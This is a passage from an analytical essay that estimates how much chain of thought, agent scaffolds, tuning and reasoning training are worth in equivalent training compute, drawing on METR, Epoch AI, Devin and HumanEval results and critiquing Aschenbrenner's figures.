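The survey's "over 9x" is the ratio of the two models' sizes, and it applies to the first two rows. With chain of thought, the smaller model beat the larger one by a wide margin on GSM8K and by about one point on MAWPS. On SVAMP and AQuA, chain of thought lowered the smaller model's score. The gains outside maths were also uneven. They reached 9x on a test of whether sentences about sport are plausible and over 67x on joining the last letters of words, but were smaller on other common-sense tests.

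On GSM8K, 9x could be far too low. Going from 62 to 540 billion parameters added 8.3 points, while chain of thought added 20.3 points to the smaller model. Extrapolating in a straight line, that gain would be worth about 200x, but the 540-billion-parameter model's 39-point gain would be worth about 26,000x, which seems implausible. The line is nearly flat because plain PaLM models could barely do these problems at any size. Wei and colleagues suggest that chain of thought helps most on hard, multi-step problems, with large models, and where "the scaling curve is relatively flat", a condition that also inflates the CEG.

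PaLM's training also inflates a gain, because Google trained all three sizes on the same 780 billion tokens. The largest model had nearly nine times as many parameters as the middle one but no extra text. The loss formula has separate terms for parameters and data. Suppose both exponents are 0.3, and each term adds 0.1 to the smaller model's loss, which is the best balance for its compute. Nine times as many parameters would cut the parameter term to 0.052 and leave the data term at 0.1, for a total of 0.152. A developer who increased parameters and text together could reach the same total with 6.3 times as much compute rather than nine.

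In this example, a technique that makes the small model perform as well as the large one is worth 6.3x, but the survey's method would report 9x. The error grows with the gap in size. A 130-fold increase in parameters with no extra text would be worth only about 25x. The InstructGPT comparison has a similar weakness, because GPT-3 models of all sizes were trained on the same amount of text. But the smallest ones may have had more text than was ideal for their compute, which would bias the estimate downward.

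Davidson and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by using newer models. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Brauner and colleagues, 2023) reports results for models of several sizes, with and without chain of thought, on eight question-answering sets. Davidson and colleagues drew a straight line between the scores of the models with 52 and 175 billion parameters and used it to calculate the gain from chain of thought for the smaller one. The gain was between 1.2x and 2x on seven of the sets. The eighth, AQuA, gave a meaningless result because the larger model did worse than the smaller one.

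Lifland and colleagues estimated a gain of about 1.5x on several tasks from the same results. They couldn't decide whether these estimates or the original ones were more relevant, and settled on 3x. They also calculated a gain of 2.4x for GPT-3.5 on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one document.

Better training explains only part of the drop from 9x to about 1.5x. Most of the newer tests involved little maths, and on AQuA, which does involve maths, chain of thought raised the largest model's score by more than 10 points. It is also uncertain how much better trained these models were. Davidson and colleagues inferred this from the paper's date and assumed that both model sizes had seen the same amount of text, as the PaLM models had.

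Aschenbrenner claimed a gain of over 10x only for "math/reasoning problems". That claim is reasonable for some arithmetic word problems and symbol puzzles, but too broad for reasoning in general, since the estimate for LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, is 1.3x.

The content of the reasoning steps also seems to matter, so it would be wrong to treat the gain as the direct result of ten times more computation per answer. When Wei and colleagues had models write a row of dots in place of the steps, the models did about as well as with no steps at all. Lanham and colleagues also found evidence against extra computation as the explanation. Writing more text therefore won't necessarily bring a proportional gain.

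### A scaffold and four baselines

The essay says that GPT-3.5 with a scaffold beats plain GPT-4 on HumanEval, but it gives no compute estimate for GPT-3.5. Davidson and colleagues put it at about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, compared with 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. Neither figure is official. If they are right, a scaffold that lets GPT-3.5 match GPT-4 is worth at least 10x in effective compute, and according to the survey, LATS does this.

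GPT-3.5 scored 48% on HumanEval without a scaffold and 86.9% with LATS. The second score easily beats the lowest of the four published GPT-4 scores that Lifland and colleagues found (67%, 80%, 82% and 87%) and roughly ties with the highest. They used the average, 79%, to fit an S-shaped curve to eleven models, and estimated the gain at about 20x. The developers of LATS confirmed to them that it multiplies running costs by about 168, rather than the 80 the survey had estimated.

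Davidson and colleagues estimate that LATS gives an effective compute gain of about 400x over an earlier agent on HotpotQA, but they call the estimate very uncertain. They infer the relationship between compute and score from only two models. GPT-4 scored 15 points higher than GPT-3.5 with ten times the compute, and LATS scored 39 points higher than the earlier agent, so the estimated gain is 10^(39/15). If GPT-4 had scored 20 points higher than GPT-3.5, the estimate would have been about 90x.

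### Context length and price

Aschenbrenner does not convert two of the essay's comparisons, for longer context and for Elo ratings, into CEGs. His longer-context chart shows how well Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash predict text as the context grows. One could get a CEG from it by finding the context length at which Flash matches Pro with a short context, then dividing Pro's training compute by Flash's. But he can only say that Flash is "presumably smaller", so the ratio is unknown.

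Even with that ratio, the result would apply only to predicting long documents. Aschenbrenner's comparison also assumes that the extra tokens are relevant to the task. For a question about a company's private code, no amount of training compute would let a model answer reliably without seeing the code, so the CEG is undefined. For a self-contained algebra problem, adding 100,000 tokens of company documents will probably do nothing, so the CEG is 1x.

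The survey covers two techniques that give a model extra information, and the gains from both vary widely. Retrieval gave a 43x gain on one set of Wikipedia text and almost none on two other datasets. Lifland and colleagues attribute the high figure to very similar text in the training data. For few-shot prompts, they list two results above 200x and six between 1x and 2x. It is reasonable to call long context a large gain for tasks that need it, but there is no single multiple to use in a forecast.

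To convert GPT-4's gain of nearly 100 Elo points into compute using the 50-fold price gap between two Claude models, we have to assume that 100 points always correspond to a price gap of that size. We also have to assume that price corresponds to compute in some fixed way.

The essay's own figures contradict the first assumption, that higher-rated models cost more. Gemini 1.5 Flash had a higher Elo rating than the original GPT-4 and cost 57 to 85 times less. Prices might track ratings among models that one company sells at the same time, but GPT-4's gain came from a year of further tuning.

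The second assumption is no safer than the first, because even if price is proportional to parameters, a 50-fold difference could mean 1.7 OOMs of compute or 3.4, depending on whether developers increased the training text in proportion. Elo also shares the InstructGPT result's weakness of relying on people's preferences.

### Errors in both directions

Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that their figures may be too high. Researchers choose tests that suit their technique. The survey also needs results for a larger model without the technique, and researchers are more likely to include one if their own model does well against it. In two cases, the models being compared came from different families. One was Toolformer, which its developers built on GPT-J and compared with GPT-3.

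Weak baselines have a similar effect. One coding model wrote its own practice puzzles, trained on the solutions that ran correctly, and then outscored a model 22 times its size that had received no extra training on coding. In another experiment in the same paper, training on unchecked solutions raised a model's score from 7.5% to 21.5%, and training on checked ones raised it to 38.2%. Nearly half of the improvement therefore didn't depend on the checking.

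Other features of the method make the figures too low. A bound can't exceed the ratio between the largest and smallest models in a paper, however good the technique is. Chain of thought helped PaLM most at 540 billion parameters, but there was no larger PaLM to compare it with. The survey also gives no CEG for most agents because they lack a baseline, and scaffolds may help most in these cases.

It's hard to tell which errors are larger. Davidson and colleagues say they lack high confidence in any individual estimate but consider the estimates informative in aggregate. They conclude that these techniques can cheaply provide improvements that would otherwise take one or two OOMs of training compute. Averaging many rough figures reduces their independent errors but not a bias they share, and nearly all of these figures come from researchers presenting their own technique. One or two OOMs fairly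 describes the gain from a good technique on tests that suited it, with the models of 2020 to 2023.

Lifland and colleagues tried to correct for this by estimating the gain on an average task. They sorted the benchmarks into five groups, such as maths, coding and question answering, and counted a gain in one group as roughly a fifth of an overall gain. For WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that can use a web browser, they started from a 20x gain on question answering. They multiplied this by two-fifths rather than one-fifth, because the browser also helps a little elsewhere, and got 8x. But a CEG is a ratio, so it should be averaged in OOMs. A gain of 20x in two of the five groups and none in the others averages 0.5 OOMs, or about 3x.

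## Experiments that keep the model and change its tuning, tools or scaffold

Changing only a base model's tuning, or the software around it, shows the cause of a difference in scores more clearly than comparing models of different sizes, but the difference still has to be converted into compute.

### METR's GPT-4 agents

Aschenbrenner's figures for METR's agent tasks come from an experiment of this kind, which METR published in March 2024. METR wanted to find out how much someone could improve a model's abilities after a safety evaluation, for example by stealing the weights and building better tools. If large improvements were easy, evaluators would have to allow a large safety margin.

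METR assembled 195 tasks in 12 families. The agents had to repair faulty servers, copy a simple web game, estimate unfamiliar quantities and use a web browser to answer GPQA science questions. METR had not used any of the tasks while developing its agents. Question answering and reasoning made up about 61% of the weight in the final score, although the essay calls these "agentic tasks". A single machine-learning experiment made up 1%, so the study is weak evidence about the work of an AI researcher.

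The first agent was the GPT-4 base model in a basic scaffold that let it run commands and Python code and gave it an example of how an agent behaves. METR then put two tuned versions of GPT-4 into the same scaffold, the original March 2023 release and OpenAI's June 2023 update. It left out GPT-4 Turbo, which probably had a different base model.

METR then kept the June version and improved the scaffold in three stages. It switched to OpenAI's chat format, then added tools for browsing, editing files, looking at images and structured reasoning. In the last stage, the agent proposed eight actions at every step and a reward model picked the best one. METR trained the reward model, a copy of GPT-4, on 8,947 human ratings of actions, so this "scaffold" stage also includes some extra tuning.

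| Model | Scaffold | Success in METR's report | Figure in the essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 base model | basic | 5 ± 2% | 5% |
| March 2023 tuning | basic | no figure in the text | 20% |
| June 2023 tuning | basic | 30 ± 6% | left out |
| June 2023 tuning | all tools and reward model | 38 ± 6% | "nearly 40%" |

The essay's numbers are accurate, but omitting the third row changes the impression they give. Aschenbrenner attributes the rise from 20% to nearly 40% to "better posttraining, tools, and agent scaffolding". More than half of that rise came from OpenAI's tuning between March and June, with the scaffold unchanged. Over the whole series, METR credits OpenAI's tuning with 26 points and its own work with 8.

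The 8-point gain was not statistically significant. If the two margins of error are independent, the gain is 8 ± 8.5 points, so the true gain could be zero or fairly large. Two popular open-source scaffolds, AutoGPT and a LangChain version of ReAct (a loop in which the model reasons, acts and looks at the result), did noticeably worse than METR's basic scaffold with the same model.

METR tentatively concluded that it is not easy to raise an agent's abilities dramatically once a developer has competently tuned the model for agency, though it expected "substantial headroom to remain". Aschenbrenner cites the study as evidence of very large gains from unhobbling. The series as a whole supports this, but most of the gain came from the kind of tuning that had already turned GPT-4 into a chatbot. The evidence for gains from tools and scaffolds, which matter more for the step from chatbot to agent,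 is much weaker.

The 26 points may also be too high. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model and thinks a better prompt would have raised the model's score. For some task families, METR first ran an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo and kept the family only if the agent had some success. This favours tasks that tuned models can do.

Other limitations may have made the measured gain smaller. METR could tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service, which allowed training on example answers but not reinforcement learning, and it didn't try several obvious techniques, such as training the agent on human demonstrations. A developer with full access to the weights might have gained more than 8 points.

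### From percentage points to OOMs

METR had also run its best scaffold with GPT-3.5 Turbo, a cheaper OpenAI model, and found that switching to GPT-4 raised the score by about as much as the tuning had. The tuning's value in compute would therefore seem to be the ratio of GPT-4's training compute to GPT-3.5 Turbo's.

But nobody outside OpenAI knows the training compute of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Davidson and colleagues' unofficial estimate of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP is for GPT-3.5, and Turbo may not have had the same base model. If Turbo did take that much compute and GPT-4 was at the bottom of its range in *Situational Awareness*, GPT-4 took 4 times as much compute as Turbo. If Turbo took only as much as GPT-3 and GPT-4 was at the top of its range, GPT-4 took about 130 times as much.

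The shape of the scaling curve is also unknown. The best agent scored 38% with GPT-4 and about 26 points less with GPT-3.5 Turbo, or near 12%. Tuning raised scores over a lower range, from 5% to 30%. If the curve is a straight line, the two gains are about equal. If it is logistic, each point near the bottom takes more compute, and tuning was worth about 1.4 times as many orders of magnitude of compute as the change of model. The table gives results for both shapes under three assumptions about compute.

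| GPT-4's compute relative to GPT-3.5 Turbo's | Tuning (5% to 30%) | Scaffold work (30% to 38%) |
|---|---|---|
| 4x | 0.6–0.8 OOMs | 0.1–0.2 OOMs |
| 10x | 1.0–1.4 OOMs | 0.2–0.3 OOMs |
| 130x | 2.1–3.0 OOMs | 0.5–0.7 OOMs |

Even these ranges leave out some of the uncertainty. A compute-equivalent gain depends on how fast untuned models improve with scale, but OpenAI had tuned both models in the comparison, and both had METR's best scaffold. The gap between them therefore shows how fast tuned agents improve. METR tested only one untuned model, which isn't enough to estimate a trend. If base models of every size can barely act as agents, the compute needed to reach 30% without tuning could be enormous.

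The ratio in the first column covers only physical compute. OpenAI had probably improved its training methods between the two models, so the gap in effective compute would be larger. METR also developed most of its techniques on GPT-4 and then reused them on GPT-3.5 Turbo. With equal effort on both models, the performance gap might have been smaller, and the tuning would then have been worth more than the step from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.

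The experiment is consistent with Aschenbrenner's remark that the gains from unhobbling are roughly as large as those from compute or algorithmic efficiency. But it is also consistent with tuning being worth less than 1 OOM, so he was right not to convert the gains from unhobbling into OOMs.

### Devin and SWE-bench

In the essay's SWE-bench example, GPT-4 fixes about 2% of real software bugs, and "with Devin's agent scaffolding it jumps to 14-23%". This wording implies that only the scaffold changed, but the original sources don't support that.

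The two higher figures come from Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024). Cognition ran its agent, Devin, on 570 of the benchmark's 2,294 bug reports, chosen at random, and Devin fixed 79 (13.86%). In a second test, on 100 bugs, Cognition gave Devin the unit tests that would decide whether each fix had worked, and Devin fixed 23%. The essay's "14-23%" combines the results of these two different tests and is not a margin of uncertainty. Cognition calls the 23% "incomparable to other results from SWE-bench".

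The tests can reveal information that no amount of training compute would let a model guess. In one of the extra successes, the program had to print an error message whose exact wording appeared in the tests but not in the bug report.

The origin of the 2% is less clear, and two reported scores round to it. In Cognition's report, the best earlier score for a system that had to find the relevant files was 1.96%, but that system used Claude 2, an Anthropic model. Contrary Research, which writes about companies for investors, gives 1.7% for GPT-4. It lists this next to a score of 4.8% for Claude 2 when it was told which files to edit, and GPT-4 probably had the same help.

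Cognition doesn't name the models inside Devin. They may have included GPT-4, but the comparison can't separate the scaffold's effect from that of a different or specially tuned model. The conditions also differed, since the earlier systems had to write a fix from the bug report and some files, while Devin had the whole codebase, could run its own tests and had up to 45 minutes. It took more than 10 minutes in 72% of its successes, which suggests that being able to try again helped a good deal.

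Devin was a real advance as a complete system. It scored nearly three times as high as the best earlier model, even when that model was told which files to edit. But this result doesn't measure how much a scaffold adds to GPT-4. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) cites a later comparison that comes closer. In that work, by Pimpale and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on a checked subset of SWE-bench with little effort to draw out its abilities and 62.2% with a lot. So large gains do occur on this kind of task without changing the model.

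### GPT-3.5 against GPT-4 on HumanEval

The essay's other example is that "simple scaffolding" lets GPT-3.5 beat plain GPT-4 on HumanEval. Aschenbrenner doesn't give a source in the text, but one likely source is Andrew Ng's newsletter column *Agentic Design Patterns Part 1*. Ng reported 48.1% for plain GPT-3.5, 67.0% for plain GPT-4 and up to 95.1% for GPT-3.5 "wrapped in an agent loop".

The column gives no source for the last figure, but it matches the best result in a paper from the previous month, *Debug like a Human* (Zhong, Wang and Shang, 2024). The paper presents LDB, a scaffold that helps a model debug its own programs. The model first writes a program. If the program fails one of the sample tests in the problem, LDB runs it again in small blocks and records the value of every variable after each block. LDB then prompts the model to find the faulty block and rewrite the program.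 This repeats up to ten times, and a separate set of hidden tests determines the score.

When GPT-3.5 both wrote and debugged the programs, LDB raised its score from 73.8% to 82.9%. The record 95.1% came from using GPT-3.5 to debug programs written by a stronger system, Reflexion. Those programs already scored 91.5%, so debugging with GPT-3.5 solved only six more of HumanEval's 164 problems.

| Source | GPT-3.5, plain | GPT-3.5 with a scaffold | GPT-4, plain |
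|---|---|---|---|
| Ng | 48.1% | up to 95.1% | 67.0% |
| Zhong and colleagues | 73.8% | 82.9% (LDB) | 87.2% |
| Stanford | not given | 83.8% (LATS) | 79.3% |

In Zhong and colleagues' comparison, GPT-3.5 with the LDB scaffold scores lower than plain GPT-4. It scores well above the GPT-4 figure in Ng's column, but so does their plain GPT-3.5. Ng's and Zhong's scores for plain GPT-3.5 differ by almost 26 points, nearly three times what LDB added. Zhong and colleagues used the June 2023 version of the model and included the sample tests in the prompt, which may explain part of the difference.

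Aschenbrenner's claim holds in the third row, which comes from a slide in Stanford's *Code Generation Lecture*. But that result uses LATS, which multiplies running costs by about 168 and is hard to call simple. The claim is true for some scaffolds and some versions of GPT-4, but it depends too much on which ones are used to support a particular number of OOMs.

LDB offers a cleaner measurement because Zhong and colleagues used the same starting programs and tests with and without it. Its 9.1-point gain covers 60–70% of the gap between their plain GPT-3.5 and plain GPT-4, depending on the shape of the curve. If GPT-4 took ten times the compute of GPT-3.5, LDB was equivalent to a 4x to 5x increase in compute. But their GPT-4 was an early version of GPT-4 Turbo, the model METR had excluded because its base was probably different, so the factor of ten is a guess.

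The gain also varied with the model and the task. On HumanEval, LDB added 9.1 points to GPT-3.5, 6.1 to CodeLlama and only 0.6 (one problem) to StarCoder, the weakest of the three. In translating programs from C++ into Python, StarCoder gained 8.0 points and GPT-3.5 gained 5.4.

### Stronger models and better scaffolds

By 2026 companies had put far more work into scaffolds, so the gains might have grown. In February METR tested two of the best known, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, against the general-purpose scaffolds it uses for its own evaluations. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in both Claude Code and ReAct, and GPT-5 in both Codex and Triframe. In Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice, several propose actions and others rate the proposals.

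METR compared the time horizons of agents using different scaffolds. A time horizon here is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an agent completes half the time. When METR recalculated the results on many random resamples of the data, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of them, and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Earlier trials with other Claude and GPT models had not shown major improvements either.

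The result is informative because the companies had optimised these scaffolds for their own models, while METR had not tuned ReAct or Triframe to any model family. But programmers use Claude Code and Codex interactively, and METR ran them without a user. GPT-5 sometimes ended a task in Codex by offering further help, although nobody was there to reply. METR also thinks that small changes, such as a prompt that discourages giving up early, could moderately improve both products. To check whether Claude Code had run out of tokens, METR quadrupled its token budget, which barely changed the result.

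Starace, an independent researcher, found much larger effects four months later. He published his hypotheses before collecting data, then ran five models in three scaffolds on 139 questions from GAIA, which tests general assistants on tasks that require browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. The first scaffold was ReAct, the second had the model play planner, actor and rater in turn, and the third had it write a full plan and then carry it out. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the second scaffold.

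That figure excludes runs that crashed because of a software fault affecting Anthropic's models. If the crashes count as wrong answers, the gap falls to 14 points. Starace considers the larger figure the corrected one, since the fault was unrelated to the scaffold's design. But the fault occurred when an attempt to fetch a web page returned an error, so the excluded runs may have involved harder questions than average, and the true gap could lie anywhere between the two figures.

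The tools differed too. ReAct had a browser that moved from page to page, while the other two scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. Starace acknowledges that comparisons with ReAct therefore mix the effects of the loop and the tools. With Opus, the other two scaffolds had almost the same advantage over ReAct, so their shared tools may explain much of the 28 points.

With the tools held constant, the choice of scaffold still mattered for some models. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 86% on the harder questions when it planned first and 75% with the planner, actor and rater. Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model, scored only about 23% on the easier questions when it planned first. For GPT-5.5, the largest gap between any two scaffolds was 6 points.

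Starace had predicted that scaffolds would matter less to more capable models. Among Anthropic's models, this was true on the easier questions once he excluded the crashed runs. The gap was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions, it was 26, 22 and 28 points, respectively. Forecasters therefore can't assume that a scaffold's value either shrinks or stays constant as models improve.

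He had switched off the models' reasoning mode to save money. The gaps might be smaller with reasoning on, because a model that plans at length before it acts may need less help from a scaffold that makes it plan.

### Why the results disagree

*Just a Wrapper?* (Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, 2026) provides broader but less controlled evidence. It analyses existing results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records the accuracy and cost of 18 models on eight sets of agent tasks, usually with one general-purpose scaffold and one built for the benchmark. In the most extreme cases, the specialised scaffold reached the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. After allowing for price and benchmark, differences between scaffolds explained more of the variation in scores than differences between models did.

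On a benchmark of scientific programming, switching to the specialised scaffold made models cheaper and more accurate. On GAIA, the switch helped some models and hurt others, and the ranking of any two models had only a 58% chance of staying the same. Gundlach and colleagues contrast this with ordinary algorithmic progress, which tends to help every model. A gain that varies from model to model can't be a fixed multiplier on effective compute.

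They also found that Claude models did exceptionally well in Claude Code on CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers. METR, using different tasks and a different baseline, found no advantage for Claude Code. It compared Claude Code with a scaffold that its staff use for serious measurements, and its preliminary tests had suggested that Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct than with Triframe. The baseline on the CORE-Bench leaderboard is a general scaffold that makes the model write Python code for every action, even a web search. Gundlach and colleagues warn that their results are relative to this baseline, and that many of the scaffolds would look far better against a baseline without tools.

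The same explanation fits most of the other results. Devin scored several times higher than competitors that could not run code. METR's basic GPT-4 agent could already run commands and Python, and months of further work added at most 8 points. If METR had started from AutoGPT, the same final agent would have appeared to gain more. The first few tools seem to bring most of the benefit. Replacing one competent scaffold with another adds little on average, although a poor match between model and scaffold can still lower scores a lot.

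This makes it hard to assign a scaffold gain to a period of years. Going from no scaffold to a good one is a large improvement, but a developer can make it only once. Counting it again for a later period would require evidence that later scaffolds are much better than good earlier ones. METR's February test, the most direct evidence on this, found no such improvement. Gundlach and colleagues say their data cover too little time to show whether scaffolds have improved.

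The baseline also depends on how much work the agent does. *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, a 2026 post by METR staff (joelbkr), argues that testers often stop agents too early or let them stop themselves. On one benchmark, agents had ten hours to improve a small model, but some quit after two to four hours on average, even though longer runs tended to score higher. On another, agents spent a few dollars on tasks that would cost hundreds of dollars in human labour. A scaffold might show a large gain merely by keeping such an agent working, and an analyst could easily attribute that gain to the scaffold's design.

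### Running costs and training compute

A compute-equivalent gain measures how much more training compute would produce the same improvement in performance, so a scaffold that only cuts the running cost by a factor of 100 does not add 2 OOMs of effective compute. Suppose an agent answers 60% of questions correctly at $10 each, and with a new scaffold it answers the same 60% at 10 cents each. The plain agent needs no extra training to match that score, so the gain is 1x, or zero OOMs. The lower running cost could still matter a great deal to a business.

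The savings that Gundlach and colleagues report may also come from comparing different models. For each scaffold, they plot the best accuracy that any model achieves at each price. At a given accuracy, the comparison might therefore be between a small model in a good scaffold and a more expensive large model in a poor one. The method Davidson and colleagues used could derive a compute-equivalent gain from that pair, but it would use the ratio of the two models' training compute, not the price ratio, which also reflects how many tokens each agent used.

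Gundlach and colleagues compare the factor of 100 to two years of progress, because the price of a given level of performance has been falling about tenfold a year. On the trend that Ho and colleagues estimated, training efficiency would improve by only about 0.9 OOMs, or 8x, over the same two years. Even if the comparison with two years of progress were exact, an analyst who entered the 100x as 2 OOMs of training efficiency would be using more than twice the correct figure.

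Spending the savings from a lower running cost on more work can improve performance, and that improvement would have a compute equivalent. Its size depends on the task. joelbkr describes a set of research-engineering problems on which scores kept rising as agents made more attempts. The agent can see its score as it works on these problems, so a scaffold can run many attempts and keep the best. METR's GPT-4 agents had only one submission per task, and their success rate had levelled off by 500,000 tokens. Making those agents 100 times cheaper and running them for longer would have added little or nothing to their scores.

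## Estimates from comparing reasoning models with their predecessors

A scaffold can make a model plan or check its work. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner suggested that a small amount of reinforcement learning might teach a model to do this without one, and to search for solutions, so that it could make good use of much longer thinking. OpenAI released the first model trained this way, o1-preview, in September 2024, three months after the essay, and the full o1 in December.

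Reasoning models are the closest test of his idea, and the early ones did use little extra training. Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI think these models probably took less than 20% more training compute than the models they started from. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, puts the increase closer to 1%.

### An S-curve for the GPT series

Ho and Berg published Epoch AI's conversion, which uses an S-curve of GPT models' scores against initial training compute, in August 2025. They paired each reasoning model with the model it probably came from, such as o1 with GPT-4o. For a logistic curve, the compute that matches a reasoning model's score p* is

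C′ = 10^(m + ln(p*/(1 − p*))/k)

where 10^m is the compute at which the curve reaches 50% and k is its steepness per OOM.

The estimate for o1 divides by GPT-4o's own compute, regardless of whether GPT-4o's score matches the curve's prediction. If GPT-4o already scored as well as the curve predicts for a model with twice its compute, a reasoning model that scored no better than GPT-4o would still appear to have a gain of 2x.

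On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, o1's gain over GPT-4o was about 9x. Ho and Berg repeated the calculation for o1-preview and o3, and on two maths tests, MATH level 5 and OTIS Mock AIME. They also compared two Anthropic models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The estimates run from 1x to 100x, centred near 10x, or 1 OOM. Aschenbrenner's hypothetical figure of 3 OOMs was for far longer thinking.

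The gain varies between tests in ways that are hard to predict. With its largest thinking budget, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained four times as much on Mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. OpenAI's models gained more on Mock AIME than on MATH, while the Claude models gained more on MATH.

### Weak points in the conversion

The pairing of models is partly guesswork. Ho and Berg treat GPT-4o as the starting point for o3, but say that OpenAI may well have built o3 on GPT-4.1. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, Epoch AI gives GPT-4o 129 points, GPT-4.1 138 and o3 147. Using GPT-4.1 as the starting point would remove nearly half of the improvement credited to reasoning. The Claude pair rests on Anthropic's description of 3.7 Sonnet as an "upgraded version" of 3.5 Sonnet, and an upgrade could include much besides reasoning training.

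The curves have few points, and they overstate how much compute alone raises scores, because OpenAI's later GPT models had better training methods as well as more compute. Suppose scores rose 30 points while compute grew by 1 OOM and better methods added the equivalent of another 0.5. The true slope would be 20 points per OOM of effective compute, but the fitted slope would be 30. A 20-point gain from reasoning would then convert to 4.6x effective compute instead of 10x. Ho and Berg acknowledge that ignoring other progress could make their estimates too low for this reason. If a reasoning model also has other upgrades over the predecessor it is compared with, they push the estimate up.

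A gain of 100x, the top of the range, implies a training run with ten times as much text if parameters and text grow by the same factor. Ho and Berg note that synthetic text could make up for a shortage of real text but would probably change the curve they are reading from.

GPT-4.5 provides a rough check. OpenAI released it in February 2025 without reasoning training, and probably used considerably more compute for it than for GPT-4o. If GPT-4.5 still does worse than o1, the ratio of GPT-4.5's compute to GPT-4o's is a lower bound on o1's gain in effective compute. The survey by Davidson and colleagues uses the same kind of bound.

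The index allows that comparison across many tests at once. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) explains the method. Each model has a capability C, each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, and the predicted score is σ(α(C − D)), where σ is an S-curve. Fitting this to 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks puts the models and benchmarks on one scale, without using information about compute or dates.

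In Epoch AI's data from September 2026, GPT-4o has 129.4 points, the larger GPT-4.5 has 137.6 and o1 has 142.7. GPT-4.5's improvement over GPT-4o is therefore about 60% of o1's. If points rise linearly with OOMs of effective compute, o1's effective compute gain over GPT-4o equals GPT-4.5's compute advantage raised to the power 1.6. An advantage of 5x would imply a gain of about 13x for o1, and an advantage of 10x would imply about 40x. This is only a plausibility check because OpenAI has not published the compute for GPT-4o or GPT-4.5, but it suggests that a 10x estimate of o1's gain is plausible and may be somewhat low.

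### How much comes from longer thinking

Reasoning models score higher partly because they write much more before answering. Ho and Berg separated this effect from that of training by using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which lets users turn extended thinking on or off. They compared its improvement over 3.5 Sonnet with extended thinking off and on, and found that training and longer thinking each contributed about half of the gain in OOMs. A 10x gain would therefore split into two factors of about 3.2x.

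However, turning off extended thinking does not hold answer length constant. Even with it off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as 3.5 Sonnet, and extended thinking multiplied the output by another 10 to 20. Some of the half that Ho and Berg attribute to training therefore comes from longer answers.

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord uses the same data to correct for this. He draws a line through 3.7 Sonnet's scores at different output lengths to estimate what it would have scored at 3.5 Sonnet's output length. The difference between that score and 3.5 Sonnet's is the benefit of training alone.

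| Benchmark | Training alone | Longer output | Share from longer output |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Ord's shares are in percentage points and Ho and Berg's are in OOMs, so the two splits would differ somewhat even if they agreed about output length. Ord also admits that a straight line is doubtful near 0% or 100%, although he finds that an S-shaped curve still gives training the smaller share. His correction is sound, but the model could not have used the extra length well without the training, so a developer would not get the second column's figures just by letting 3.5 Sonnet write more.

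The split determines how to interpret the 10x in a forecast of effective compute. Spending more training compute on a model of the same size would improve it without changing the price of an answer, but most of the gain from reasoning training requires the user to pay for an answer 20 to 60 times as long.

### Which tasks gain

Ho and Berg also looked at every benchmark in Epoch AI's collection that had scores for both models in a pair. About a tenth showed essentially no improvement, and most of the others improved by more than 5 percentage points. They didn't convert these results into compute. Doing so would require a separate curve for each benchmark.

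Scores improved most clearly in maths. The tests with little or no improvement include GeoBench, in which a model guesses where a photograph was taken, and a test of creative fiction. OpenAI reportedly found little improvement from GPT-4o to o1-preview in personal writing and editing. One explanation is that a computer can check a maths answer, which gives reinforcement learning a clear reward, but can't check a short story in the same way.

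The explanation does not fit every case. Reasoning models do better on VPCT, which also uses images, and several of them beat GPT-4.5 on AidanBench, a test of open-ended, creative answers. Ho and Berg conclude that the size of the gain on a particular test is hard to predict. They also warn that benchmarks mostly consist of closed questions with checkable answers, so the share of real tasks that show no gain is probably higher than the tenth found among benchmarks.

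Sources disagree about how much reasoning training helps in science. *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025) cites several earlier studies in which reasoning-focused post-training helped most in maths and barely at all in science. Those results are hard to reconcile with the 9x estimate for o1 on GPQA Diamond, unless the studies used weaker training or models with too little scientific knowledge to reason about.

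Reasoning models' gains in logic are also narrower than one might expect. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) tests everyday inferences. For example, someone who hears "I'll pay you if you mow the lawn" usually concludes that they won't be paid otherwise, which doesn't follow in formal logic. Reasoning models were nearly perfect where everyday inference agrees with textbook logic and much worse where the two differ.

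Controlled experiments suggest that the gain also depends on what the model has already learned. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) varied how many hard problems a model saw in its initial training. Reinforcement learning added little when the model had seen many and helped most when it had seen a limited number. In the latter case, it raised the success rate on much harder problems by over 22 points, with a problem counted as solved if any of 128 attempts was right.

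Reasoning training also does not make up for weak pretraining. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) covers models pretrained with 6.5 × 10¹⁶ to 6.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and then trained on written-out puzzle solutions. Among models of the same size, those with more pretraining still performed better afterwards. The largest of these runs used less than a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, so the result may not carry over to frontier models. But both experiments are evidence against forecasters applying a constant 10x to any base model.

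### From the first reasoning models to those of 2026

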